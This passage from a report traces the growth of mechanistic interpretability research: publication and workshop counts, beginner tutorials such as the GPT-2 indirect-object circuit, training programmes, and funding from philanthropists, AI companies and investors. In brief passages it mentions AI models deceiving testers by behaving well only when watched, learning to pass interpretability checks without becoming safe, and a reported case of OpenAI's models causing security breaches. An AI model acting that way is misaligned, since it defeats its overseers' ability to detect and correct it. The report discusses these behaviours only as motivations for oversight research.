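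Changes in where people published probably explain much of the gap. In 2022, most of the community posted results on a forum. Someone who did that and then published at NeurIPS in 2025 would raise the paper count without adding anyone to the field. Conference papers also appear months after the research, so the jump in 2025 partly reflects people who had joined in 2024 or earlier.

Khanbayov and Kurban expect 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. To reach that, the count would have to grow by 1.7 to 2.2 times a year, slower than its recent pace. They argue that the use of language models in fields such as medicine and law will sustain demand for explanations, so growth will be flatter but last longer. The argument is plausible, but the range doesn't come from a model fitted to this topic, so relying on it would be unwise.

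### Workshops

Workshops are one- or two-day meetings attached to a large conference. They have a lower bar for acceptance than the main conference and show new activity sooner. By 2024, mechanistic interpretability had enough people to fill one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* announced what it called the first academic workshop on the subject, and described it as a "lagging indicator" that the field was gaining legitimacy.

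The workshop has since run twice more, at NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2026. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, by three of the workshop's programme chairs (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026), reports 143 submissions for the first edition, 320 for the second and 801 for the third. Submissions grew 5.6-fold in two years, or about 2.4-fold a year. They slightly more than doubled in the first 17 months or so, then grew two and a half times in the next seven.

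The chairs suspect that AI tools contributed to the last jump, because AI agents can now easily run an experiment and write it up as something that looks like a paper. They and their colleagues rejected 59 of the 801 submissions before review, for incomprehensible abstracts or serious fabrication of references. They also ran all the papers through Pangram, which detects AI-written text, and found that such text became more common with each edition. Single-author papers, which tended to contain more AI-written text, rose from 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026.

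None of this fully explains the growth. Without single-author papers, submissions still rose from roughly 130 in 2024 to 610 in 2026, a 4.7-fold increase. Pangram's score is also based only on writing style, so a high score may mean that a careful researcher used AI to improve their English.

The chairs' figures also allow a rough count of first authors, who usually do most of the work on a paper. People who were first author on several papers accounted for roughly 6% of submissions in 2024 and 19% in 2026, when one person submitted six. Allowing for these repeats, there must have been around 700 different first authors in 2026, compared with just under 140 in 2024. So most of the growth in submissions came from more people submitting, and only a little from people submitting more papers each.

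These 700 people don't all work on interpretability full time. Many could be students with one project, and some may have done little beyond prompting an AI agent. If they spent an average of three months a year on it, to pick a number purely for illustration, they would add up to 175 full-time equivalents. So an insider's "hundreds" and a much smaller full-time count could both be right.

Adding workshop submissions to conference papers would also count some research twice, because the call for papers, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, invited work that ICML had already accepted and work under review at NeurIPS. The workshop series doesn't cover everyone in the field. The older language research community still has its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, whose *Accepted Papers* page lists 28 full papers for 2025, including one benchmark for sparse autoencoders.

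*Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the workshop's third edition, puts attendance at the NeurIPS 2025 workshop at more than 600. Attendance is a looser measure than submissions, because many people at a conference drop in on popular topics they don't work on. Similarly, far more people joined the circuits project's Slack channel in 2020 than did the research.

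Some of the workshop's growth reflects the growth of AI research in general. ICML (2026) received 247 workshop proposals on all subjects, up from about 150 the year before. Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026), a notice about one of the university's papers, gives a total of 23,918 submissions to the main conference. But workshop proposals rose by only about 65% in a year, while submissions to the interpretability workshop rose 150% in seven months, so the field was still growing faster than AI research in general in 2026.

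### The years of fastest growth

The table brings the measures together. A dash means there is no figure for that year. The low end of the 2025 range for people counts staff at McAleese's ten interpretability organisations, leaving out Anthropic. The high end includes Anthropic and all the safety staff he lists at DeepMind and OpenAI.

| Year | People | Organisations labelled interpretability | Papers at five conferences | Share of papers there | Papers in Web of Science | Workshop submissions |
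|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 10 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| 2021 | – | 1 | – | – | – | – |
| 2022 | – | 3 | – | – | 3 | – |
| 2023 | – | 4 | 13 | 0.11% | 9 | – |
| 2024 | – | 10 | 27 | 0.19% | 23 | 143 |
| 2025 | 82–167 FTEs, plus most academics | 10 | 100 | 0.51% | – | 320 |
| 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | 801 |

The field probably grew fastest in 2024 and 2025. More than half of the labelled organisations date from 2024, and the largest jump in conference papers came in 2025. That is about the delay one would expect if new researchers needed some months to publish their first results. McAleese's list shows no new organisations in 2025, but this is poor evidence of a slowdown because he compiled it in September, and organisations only a few months old are easy to overlook.

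The field may have grown just as fast in percentage terms between 2020 and 2022 as it did in the later wave. It went from about ten researchers to five organisations and an unknown number of academics and independent researchers, which could easily have meant doubling every year. Because the field was so small, this added far fewer people than the later growth did, and the two periods can't be compared properly without a headcount for 2022.

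The field clearly kept growing into 2026, but probably by less than the workshop's submission count suggests. How much it grew depends largely on how many of the workshop's new first authors stay, and a full-year paper count won't be available until NeurIPS in December. If accepted papers increase much more slowly than workshop submissions, the surge will seem to have come more from manuscripts that were easy to produce than from a comparable rise in the number of working researchers.

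## Why was the field easy to join?

In 2020 only about ten people were working on circuits, and their methods had taken thousands of hours to develop. By the end of 2022, a beginner could copy a published method, run it on a borrowed graphics card and pick a problem from a list of 200. Much of this change happened in about a year, starting with papers about transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

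### The first papers on transformers

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and layers called MLPs process each token separately. Every head and MLP adds its result to the residual stream. The final list determines a score for each possible next token.

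Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out what a transformer computes if it has no MLPs and at most two layers. Since the heads only add to the stream, the output is a sum over the routes that information can take through the model. With one layer, this gives:

scores for the next token = direct route + route through head 1 + route through head 2 + …

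The direct route uses only the current token, so it learns pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". The other routes also use information from earlier tokens. An attention head's weights separate into one part that determines which earlier tokens it attends to and another that determines what it copies from them, and researchers can study each part independently.

Tracing every route that information can take works well for tiny models and badly for larger ones. With 12 heads per layer, information can go through any one of the heads or skip the layer, so two layers have 13 × 13 = 169 routes, few enough for a person to go through. Twelve such layers have about 23 trillion, even without MLPs. Elhage and colleagues also described their poor understanding of MLPs as a major weakness. Still, newcomers now had a common vocabulary and some models small enough to learn on. Anthropic released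 explanatory videos with the paper, and an early reader recommended them to newcomers in a post called *Transformer Circuits*.

Two papers that Anthropic published in 2022 also helped newcomers. The first, according to the index of Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, came out in March and explored whether induction heads are the main mechanism by which language models learn from earlier parts of a text. It also gave newcomers a simple test. They could give a model a random sequence of tokens, repeated once, and see which heads, during the repeat, attend to the token that followed the current one the first time. Random text has no grammar or meaning to confuse the result, and anyone could run the test on any model with public weights. The second, *Toy Models of Superposition*, used networks small enough for readers to train themselves.

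### Finding a circuit in GPT-2 small

Unlike the material described above, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) showed beginners how to explain something a real language model does. It explained one behavior of GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads that OpenAI had released in 2019. Most of the team worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley.

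The task was to finish sentences in which one person gives something to another, for example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and GPT-2 small gives it a higher score than "John" in 99.3% of such sentences. The team measured the difference between the two names' scores before the model converts them to probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

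To find the heads responsible, the team developed path patching, a more targeted form of activation patching:

1. Write a second version of the sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name is an obvious answer.
2. Run the model on both versions and save every head's output.
3. Run the original again, but change what one head contributes directly to the final scores, using its output from the second version. The other heads keep their original outputs.
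4. Record how far the preference for "Mary" falls, and average this over many sentences.
5. Do the same for every other head.

A large fall means the head was supplying information about the answer, because its replacement output comes from a sentence that has no answer. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of them raised the score of the right name. They attended mainly to "Mary" and seemed to copy whichever name they attended to, so the team called them name movers. To check this, the team calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

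The team then worked backwards, applying path patching to the inputs that determine where the name movers attend, and found four heads that steer them away from "John". Those four depend on earlier heads that detect, at the second "John", that the name has already appeared. Some of the earlier heads were induction heads, which do a different job here than in Anthropic's account. Overall, the model identifies the repeated name, keeps the name movers from attending to it, and copies the other name.

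The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. When the team replaced the other heads' outputs with their averages over the three-name sentences, the model kept 87% of its preference for the right name. But the circuit failed a harder test of whether it was complete, in which removing some of its heads should affect the circuit and the whole model about equally. The team searched for the worst cases and found sets of heads whose removal left the two preferences as much as 3.09 apart, nearly as large as the model's original preference of 3.56. The team also didn't study the MLPs, although the model can't do the task with only the first MLP working.

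In a comment on the team's companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object*, one of the paper's authors reported testing the circuit with a stricter method. The circuit kept 50% of the preference in one version of the test and 22% in another. So the best-known example for beginners to copy was a partial explanation, as its authors had acknowledged from the start.

### Why one person could do similar work

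The project needed very little equipment. GPT-2 small takes up less than a gigabyte, so it fits easily on one graphics card, and path patching every head takes 144 short runs per sentence. The researchers didn't train anything or pay people to label data. They generated sentences from 15 templates, and a computer could score each answer by comparing two numbers.

The team also used the circuit to design further experiments. The circuit relies on finding the name that appears only once, so they added a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. One author took about an hour to think of examples like this, though the team admitted they could have found them without the circuit.

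These experiments were easier to run than to interpret, and a beginner working alone could easily have published a mistake that the team caught. In early versions, the team replaced activations with their averages over the original kind of sentence. Those averages no longer indicated which name appeared twice, but they still indicated that one did. The heads that detect repetition therefore seemed unimportant, and the team had to redo the comparison with the three-name sentences.

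Later newcomers found plenty to do with the same example. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, which began as a draft for a MATS application, tested the model on all 9 million sentences that one group of the original templates could produce. The model failed for a significant share of the names, including Lisa. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still used the task because it is easy to score and allows comparison with earlier work. Such studies are easy to run and useful for learning, but each further study of one sentence pattern in a 2019 model probably adds less than the last.

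### Tools, tutorials and a list of problems

Neel Nanda, who had worked on the 2021 framework at Anthropic, probably did more than anyone to make these methods available to outsiders. His software library, TransformerLens, can load a language model and save all its internal activations with a single command. Wang and colleagues had released their code as a version of the same library, which then had a different name.

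TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* shows a beginner how to study the indirect-object circuit on Google Colab, which provides graphics cards through a web browser. The notebook uses eight sentences and gets an average preference of 3.55, almost the same as the figure in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which used 100,000. It openly gives up some rigour to find suggestive evidence quickly. Nanda introduced *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, his video interview with three of the paper's authors, by guessing that this was only the third well-understood circuit in a real model. A beginner could therefore get close to the limits of what was known after reading a handful of papers.

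Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which he began publishing in late 2022, helped newcomers choose a project. He graded the problems from A to D. After some preparation, a beginner was supposed to be able to finish an A problem in a few days to two weeks, and a C problem could fill an internship of two or three months. D problems were ambitious ideas that still needed planning. Several problems came from the new papers. For example, Wang and colleagues had found that when they disabled the name movers, other heads took over and the preference fell by only 5%. Nanda suggested looking for other kinds of backup head.

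Neel Nanda called the field "full of low-hanging fruit" but warned that research is hard to learn without a mentor and that his time estimates were rough guesses. Jay Bailey, a reader, made the *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems in Interpretability* so that people could find collaborators and avoid duplicating work. Any number of people could use the list, but once a beginner had solved a problem, it was worth less to the next.

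Other resources cut the preparation time. ARENA, a course in AI safety engineering, has coding exercises by Callum McDougall that start with building a transformer and go on to patching and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Newcomers could also study SAEs without training their own, which takes a lot of computing power for a large model. EleutherAI and others released SAEs they had trained, and Neuronpedia, a public website, lets people look up an SAE's features and the text that activates them.

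### Two ways in: REMIX and MATS

In October 2022 Redwood Research tried to recruit many researchers at once. Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues (2022), in *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*, said they expected to accept 30 to 50 people, with travel, housing and pay included. Even 30 would have been a lot for such a small field. Applicants needed some Python and linear algebra but no interpretability experience. Participants were to reproduce some of the results on indirect objects by Friday of the first week. Redwood ran the month-long programme that winter but doesn't seem to have published how many people took part.

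Redwood thought this was possible because it had a new way to check the work, called causal scrubbing. The method runs many tests of an explanation by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. If performance drops, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Passing the tests doesn't prove the explanation right, but with them a few experienced people could review many beginners' projects much faster.

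Buck Shlegeris, who ran research at Redwood and helped make the field easier to enter, saw limits to the kind of project that beginners could do. Redwood had chosen tasks it expected to be easy, which he compared to looking for lost keys only under a streetlight. When the team studied how the model chooses between "is" and "was", it found a huge number of small effects and no neat algorithm, and he suspected that most behaviour was more like this. He still found new examples useful, but thought it plausible that they would become less useful after about ten more projects.

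*MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* reports that a fifth of the final projects in that training programme's summer cohort involved mechanistic interpretability. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 52% of the next cohort's presentations involved interpretability, but this is a broader category, so the two figures don't show how fast interest grew. The winter cohort had 63 scholars, chosen from 429 applicants. Its organisers estimated that all of technical AI safety had about 500 researchers. They worried that a programme of this size could steer the field by accident, and planned to reduce interpretability's share of the programme.

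| Programme | People |
|---|---|
| REMIX, winter 2022–23 | 30–50 planned |
| MATS, winter 2023–24, all subjects | 63 |
| Nanda's MATS stream, winter 2023–24 | 30 in training, then 10 in research |
| Nanda's MATS stream, 2025 call | about 32 in training, then about 8 in research |
| MATS, 2026, all subjects | about 120 per cohort |

The last row comes from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, which doesn't report how many of the 120 work on interpretability. Nanda's stream hadn't grown by 2025, though the field had grown a lot.

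His stream also shows that carefully chosen beginners can need little supervision. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29* offers each pair of scholars an hour and a half of his time a week, or six hours in total for four pairs, plus some support by message. Each pair writes a paper in a 12-week research phase, and all recent scholars had published theirs at a leading machine learning conference. However, these scholars had already passed an application and a five-week trial, so their record is weak evidence of how an average applicant would do.

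Mentors were still the bottleneck at MATS. In winter 2023–24, 95% of them said taking on another scholar would have left them less time for their own projects. Tutorials and free software let far more people attempt a first project, but couldn't increase the number of experienced researchers available to correct those projects.

### What it cost to join other agendas

Mechanistic interpretability was easier to enter than some other AI safety agendas because researchers could use less capable models. In 2022 the most capable models belonged to a few companies, and outsiders generally couldn't see inside them, but a circuits researcher could do respectable work on a model three years old. Scalable oversight, for example, was harder to enter because it is the study of how people can supervise AI systems on work they can't easily check, which requires a model capable enough to make checking difficult.

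Theoretical agendas need hardly any computing power but take longer to learn. Vanessa Kosoy, another mentor in the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, works on a mathematical theory of learning agents. Newcomers to that work need to know a lot of advanced mathematics before they can judge whether an idea is new or even correct. In interpretability, Nanda advises newcomers who know some Python and machine learning to spend at most a month on the basics before starting research. They can then get experimental results within minutes or hours, although the answers may be wrong.

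Evaluating AI models also took few resources. Someone testing a model for dangerous abilities can often do it by sending text to a company's system and reading the replies. A third of the summer 2023 MATS projects involved evaluations or demonstrations, while a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. The few resources needed for experiments help to explain why newcomers chose interpretability over theory, but not why they chose it over evaluations.

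### Would they have come anyway?

The order of events counts against the simplest version of the obvious alternative explanation, which is that people would have started looking inside language models even without the tutorials, because the models had become famous and many were freely available.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI releases GPT-2 small |
| December 2021 | *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* |
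| March 2022 | Induction heads paper |
| September 2022 | *Toy Models of Superposition* |
| October 2022 | Redwood invites applications for REMIX |
| November 2022 | Indirect-object circuit; ChatGPT follows at the end of the month |
| Late 2022 | Nanda starts publishing his 200 problems |
| February 2023 | Meta releases its first Llama model to researchers |

GPT-2 small was available for almost three years before the framework paper and almost four before the indirect-object circuit. NLP researchers were studying open models throughout, but no comparable wave of newcomers took up circuits. So open weights were necessary for the later growth but weren't enough to start it. ChatGPT can't have caused the first wave either, because Redwood was already recruiting and Conjecture, a London company, had already reported a surge of interest before ChatGPT came out. But GPT-3 had drawn attention to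 language models in 2020, which may have helped.

The boom probably explains more of the growth after 2023 than before it. If mechanistic interpretability papers had grown only as fast as language model papers, Khanbayov and Kurban's conference count would have risen from 13 in 2023 to about 51 in 2025, rather than to 100. On this rough estimate, the boom accounts for 38 of the 87 additional papers, or a little under half. It could account for more if it also made researchers more eager to explain the models they were using.

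Growing concern about AI risk, funding for more positions, and sparse autoencoders, which gave people something new to try, may also explain some of the rest of the growth. The tools and tutorials were themselves partly a response to demand, since Nanda had more reason to write tutorials once people were asking how to begin. The evidence is consistent with the view that the papers and tools of 2021 and 2022 made the first wave possible, and the boom then brought in many more people by the same route. Without the tools, some of them would probably have gone into evaluations or ordinary language model research.

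### How the advice changed

Nanda's list dated quickly. In July 2024 he added a note saying he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems, partly because it didn't mention SAEs. By 2025, one person could no longer easily survey the field. The list's closest successor, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, appeared that year and drew on about 30 researchers from 18 organisations.

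By September 2025 Nanda was recommending something closer to an apprenticeship. After the first month, he advised, beginners should spend a few weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, then work in sprints of one or two weeks and abandon most projects that weren't going well. He still told them to begin by extending an existing paper, but also to avoid fads and compare their results with simple baselines. He suggested that they often start by just talking to the model, since that had been enough for one project he supervised. In December he added that he was pessimistic about fully reverse engineering networks and preferred more practical goals. A newcomer who had followed the 2022 papers closely could have spent months learning to do something that Nanda, one of the best-known teachers of those papers, no longer recommended as a goal.

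A first project had also become easier to produce. In 2025 Nanda was telling beginners that language models were already better at the subject than they were, and by 2026 AI agents could write plausible-looking workshop papers. Finishing a small project was then much weaker evidence that someone could write the code and follow the method than it had been in 2022. Applicants had to show that they could choose a good question and notice when an answer was wrong, which are harder to learn from tutorials.

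## Who paid for the growth?

AI companies paid many of the field's salaries. Google and OpenAI employed the people who wrote the first circuits papers, and in September 2025 Anthropic and the startup Goodfire employed 69 of the 122 staff that McAleese counted at interpretability organisations. Philanthropists gave grants to academics, most of whom are not in that count. Venture capitalists did not invest heavily until 2025.

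### Open Philanthropy's first request

In late 2021, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered up to $1 million per project over at most two years in its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their designers intend. The request covered measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback on models, interpretability, and making models truthful and honest. Anyone could apply, including people without an employer.

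*Interpretability* (Bergal and Beckstead, 2021) contains the brief Chris Olah wrote for applicants. Olah argued that testing catches the failures people think to test for, and that engineers catch many of the others in ordinary software by reading the code, which they can't do with a neural network. If researchers could translate a network's weights into algorithms that people understand, auditors could review the network much as they review code.

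He had some evidence that this would reveal surprises. Researchers had looked inside CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, and found neurons related to topics such as religion, pregnancy and mental health. One neuron for Asian culture made the phrase "I feel pressured" more likely. Most work on bias in AI focused on a few categories such as race and gender, so ordinary testing could easily have missed that link.

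Olah preferred a rigorous account of a small part of a network to a loose account of the whole, and he didn't yet require a safety application. But he wanted methods that could eventually explain an entire network, which was a long way off. The largest circuit anyone had reverse engineered, the one for curves, had about 50,000 parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, 3.5 million times as many.

He also asked whether researchers could "unfold" a network in superposition into a larger one whose neurons each have a single meaning. Sparse autoencoders later became the field's main attempt at this, so Open Philanthropy was offering to fund work on an important question before the field had settled on a method.

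### Why Paul Christiano had become more optimistic

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano responded within days or weeks in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (Christiano, 2021). He wrote that he was much more optimistic about mechanistic interpretability than he had been four years earlier, and gave Olah a lot of the credit for championing it in the meantime. He thought it could at least give a clear warning that a model was behaving well only because people were watching.

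The hand-built curve circuit excited Christiano most. When Olah's colleagues switched off the curve neurons in their image classifier, its accuracy fell by 3.3%. Replacing them with a hand-written version recovered half of the loss. Christiano thought this was the right kind of test, but the sample was so small that he couldn't rule out noise. He wanted a replacement that worked at least as well as the original, and suggested building one as a good first project for a newcomer.

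Christiano disagreed slightly with Open Philanthropy about scale. The funder was especially interested in proposals for applying the methods to larger models. He thought researchers should mostly ignore scale until they understood small pieces well, since a computer could probably repeat their steps on a large model later. He called his comments "off-the-cuff" and said he wasn't an expert, but they are still useful evidence that the vision work alone had shifted a prominent outsider's opinion before Anthropic published its first paper on transformer circuits.

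### Where the grants went

Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* puts the total at $16.6 million, with an award date of April 2022. Good Ventures is the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving. It names 24 recipients, six of them for interpretability:

- David Bau, Northeastern University
- Eugene Belilovsky, Concordia University
- Ruth Fong, Princeton
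- Surya Ganguli, Stanford
- Roger Grosse, University of Toronto
- Yonatan Belinkov, Technion

Good Ventures doesn't split the total by direction. If all 24 had received the same amount, the six would have had about $4.2 million between them.

Belinkov seems to have been a late addition. In March 2024 Open Philanthropy listed the other five and a total of $15.7 million. By May 2025 it had added only his name, and the total had risen by about $905,000. He is a founder of BlackboxNLP, so the money supported the older community as well as the newer one.

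Bau later received another $562,128 over two years from Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures' partner, to study how language models work. Open Philanthropy also recommended $737,000 over two years for a group led by Atticus Geiger, to pay for research, free course materials on mechanistic interpretability and a programme of mentorship, one of the field's scarcest resources.

These were small sums compared with a company's payroll. If an interpretability researcher costs $400,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 40 people McAleese lists at Anthropic would cost $16 million a year, about as much as the 2021 programme awarded across all its directions.

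### Why AI companies paid

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company's founders decided to make interpretability central to the company and to apply it to language models. Olah was one of the founders, so Anthropic started with the field's best-known researcher and didn't have to recruit a team leader.

Amodei's main reason was safety. A model trying to deceive people might behave well in every test, so he wanted interpretability to provide an independent check on its intentions, much as a doctor uses a scan. He also hoped it could show what dangerous knowledge a model has and help block "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

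Amodei had commercial reasons too. Some businesses can't use a model if they can't explain its decisions, and in mortgage lending the law requires an explanation. He wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage" in such industries, and told competitors who disliked this to invest more themselves. He wrote the essay four years after Anthropic's founding, so it can't show how much these reasons mattered in 2021, when the company had no product to sell.

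Google and OpenAI began circuits research on language models after Anthropic did, but both had paid for Olah's earlier work on images. In 2024 OpenAI published sparse autoencoders for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released a large, free set of them for its Gemma models. Their motives are harder to establish than Anthropic's. Both employed people who worried about AI risk, and neither would have wanted to leave a promising line of research to a rival.

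### What Amodei asked for

Amodei thought interpretability would probably become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced AI within five to ten years. He feared this would be too late, because AI systems with the abilities of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

His evidence included Anthropic's version of the auditing game that Olah had proposed years earlier. Several teams found the planted flaw, and some made good use of interpretability tools. This was encouraging, though the exercise can't show how often the tools would catch a flaw that nobody planted.

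Amodei urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, and academics and neuroscientists to work on it. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed making the tests mandatory, because nobody yet knew what a law should require. He also wanted controls on chip exports to China, so that democracies could use some of their lead in AI to give interpretability time to mature.

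He didn't ask governments to pay for the research. The essay was also a recruiting notice for Anthropic, and export controls could help American AI companies whatever happened to interpretability. Both points are reasons to be careful about treating the essay as a neutral assessment of where money was most needed, though they don't undermine his technical argument.

### What Open Philanthropy wanted by 2025

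Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) was much larger than its predecessor. The funder expected to spend about $40 million over five months, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million, and was willing to spend substantially more if the proposals were good enough. It listed 21 research areas, put stars on eight favourites and put daggers on three for which it would set a high bar. Eight of the 21 concerned a model's internals or how readable its reasoning is:

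| Area | Mark | What Open Philanthropy wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | Star | Practical uses of a model's internals |
| White-box estimation of rare misbehavior | Star | Estimates for behaviour too rare to find by sampling |
| Activation monitoring | None | Probes that catch bad behaviour as it happens |
| Finding feature representations | None | Methods that go beyond sparse autoencoders |
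| Toy models for interpretability | None | Small networks that help explain large ones |
| Externalizing reasoning | None | Models that do more of their reasoning in readable text |
| Interpretability benchmarks | None | Standard tasks for comparing methods |
| More transparent architectures | Dagger | Language models designed to be easier to understand |

In its guide for applicants, Open Philanthropy (2025) required those in the first area to compare their method with the best "black-box" alternative, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs. To show why this mattered, the funder cited an attempt to reduce a model's bias by adjusting features from a sparse autoencoder, which had worked no better than rewording the prompt. For work on rare misbehaviour, it was especially enthusiastic only about researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds.

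Open Philanthropy also had reservations about the areas it left unmarked. It called sparse autoencoders a significant breakthrough, but some of their errors seemed to persist, and it preferred new approaches to small modifications. It knew of no case in which activation monitoring had proved useful for realistic oversight. Benchmarks were necessary because researchers still disagreed about how to measure progress. It did mark transparent architectures with a dagger, because they had attracted more interest than their practical prospects justified and its staff might not be able to tell good proposals from bad.

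In 2021 Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work on understanding a network even if the result had no immediate use. By 2025 the interpretability projects it most wanted to fund had to do something useful, preferably better than a simpler method could. It still accepted proposals for basic research, and it warned that its list of research areas favoured those its evaluators knew and wasn't an objective ranking. The list therefore reflects one large funder's priorities, and applicants could reasonably disagree with them.

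Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, well above the $40 million, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. That total covers all of technical AI safety, so it can't be compared directly with spending on interpretability.

### Venture capital

Goodfire was less than a year old when it raised $50 million in April 2025. The venture firm Menlo Ventures led the round and Anthropic also invested, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. The money was for research and for Ember, a platform that gives customers access to the features inside a model. Amodei mentioned in his essay, published the same month, that Anthropic was investing in interpretability startups.

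Ten months later, in February 2026, Goodfire raised three times as much. The company's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports a $150 million round at a valuation of $1.25 billion. B Capital, an investor in the previous round, led this one. Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026) lists Salesforce Ventures and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among the new investors.

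| Goodfire's funding | Amount |
|---|---|
| Before April 2025 | about $9 million |
| April 2025 | $50 million |
| February 2026 | $150 million |

Torrence's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B* reports that the company raised $209 million in total. The first row is that total minus the two later rounds. Goodfire alone raised more than twelve times what Open Philanthropy awarded from its 2021 request.

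The next possible buyer was OpenAI. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The reported price was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation, but it is weak evidence of what Goodfire is worth because OpenAI was only exploring a purchase. The timing does suggest that OpenAI wanted to know why its models had misbehaved, which is close to the use Olah had proposed in 2021.

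Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata had studied curve detectors at OpenAI.

### Public money

Governments paid for some of the equipment. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation awarded $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, which David Bau leads at Northeastern. The project runs large open models on shared computers and lets researchers elsewhere inspect and alter the models' activations. Academics can then study models too large for their own group's graphics cards.

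The sources of money sometimes overlapped. Open Philanthropy supported Bau's research in 2022, for example, and the government then paid for infrastructure that other groups could use. A company has little reason to fund such infrastructure, because most of the benefit goes to people outside it.

### Did money lead or follow results?

Different funders came in at different stages:

| Date | Money | What researchers had already shown |
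|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | Salaries at Google and OpenAI | How to picture what a neuron responds to |
| 2021 | Anthropic makes interpretability a priority | Circuits in an image classifier |
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy's grants | Early circuits in small language models |
| April 2025 | Goodfire raises $50 million | Millions of features in a commercial model |
| February 2026 | Goodfire raises $150 million | Some circuits in commercial models |

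Anthropic took the largest scientific risk. It committed to studying language models when the best evidence came from image models, and then, by Amodei's account, superposition blocked progress for a while. An employer that needed quick results might have closed the team. Open Philanthropy also wrote its request for proposals before the main transformer papers, but its grants came too late to fund the first of them.

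Venture capital followed the field's early growth. All ten interpretability organisations on McAleese's list existed before either of Goodfire's large funding rounds. The $200 million Goodfire raised in 2025 and 2026 therefore can't explain that growth, though it may explain much of what comes next.

Funders provided money after each proof that the methods worked, and that money paid for attempts at harder problems. The later money was still needed, because few people can train sparse autoencoders on a commercial model without a company's support.

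### Does commercial demand make grants less useful?

For some kinds of work, a grant adds less when companies are also hiring. Suppose a grant pays three researchers to build tools, and companies would otherwise have hired two of them to build similar ones. The grant then adds only one researcher's work to the field, plus whatever the other two do differently. In 2021 almost nobody else would have hired such researchers. By 2026 a good engineer could apply to Goodfire or one of several AI companies, so a philanthropist who pays for general tools is more likely to displace private money.

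Grants may also buy less than they used to, because a startup with $150 million can offer salaries that a university can't match. The people it hires might otherwise have supervised students, so commercial money can create jobs while making the shortage of mentors worse.

A company's customers may want something different from what safety requires. Goodfire wants to edit and design models as well as understand them, and Torrence reports that the company is working on retraining them. Amodei warned against training production models directly on the results of interpretability tools, because a model might learn to pass the tool's tests without becoming safe. Christiano had raised the same concern in 2021. As companies use these tools more to shape their models, it becomes more valuable to have researchers who reserve some methods for independent checks.

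Companies also have little reason to pay for research that might make their products look bad. A public benchmark could show that an expensive interpretability tool does no better than a well-written prompt. That would help people decide whether to rely on the tool, but it would hurt the company selling it. Open Philanthropy's 2025 list included benchmarks and fair comparisons, and the case for philanthropic money is stronger for these than for another general-purpose platform.

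When an AI company buys an interpretability startup, it gets the startup's researchers and tools, but outsiders may lose an independent group that could have inspected the company's models. If OpenAI or a rival bought Goodfire, philanthropists would have more reason to support auditors that no AI company owns, even if total spending on interpretability rose.

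## What did the early entrants gain?

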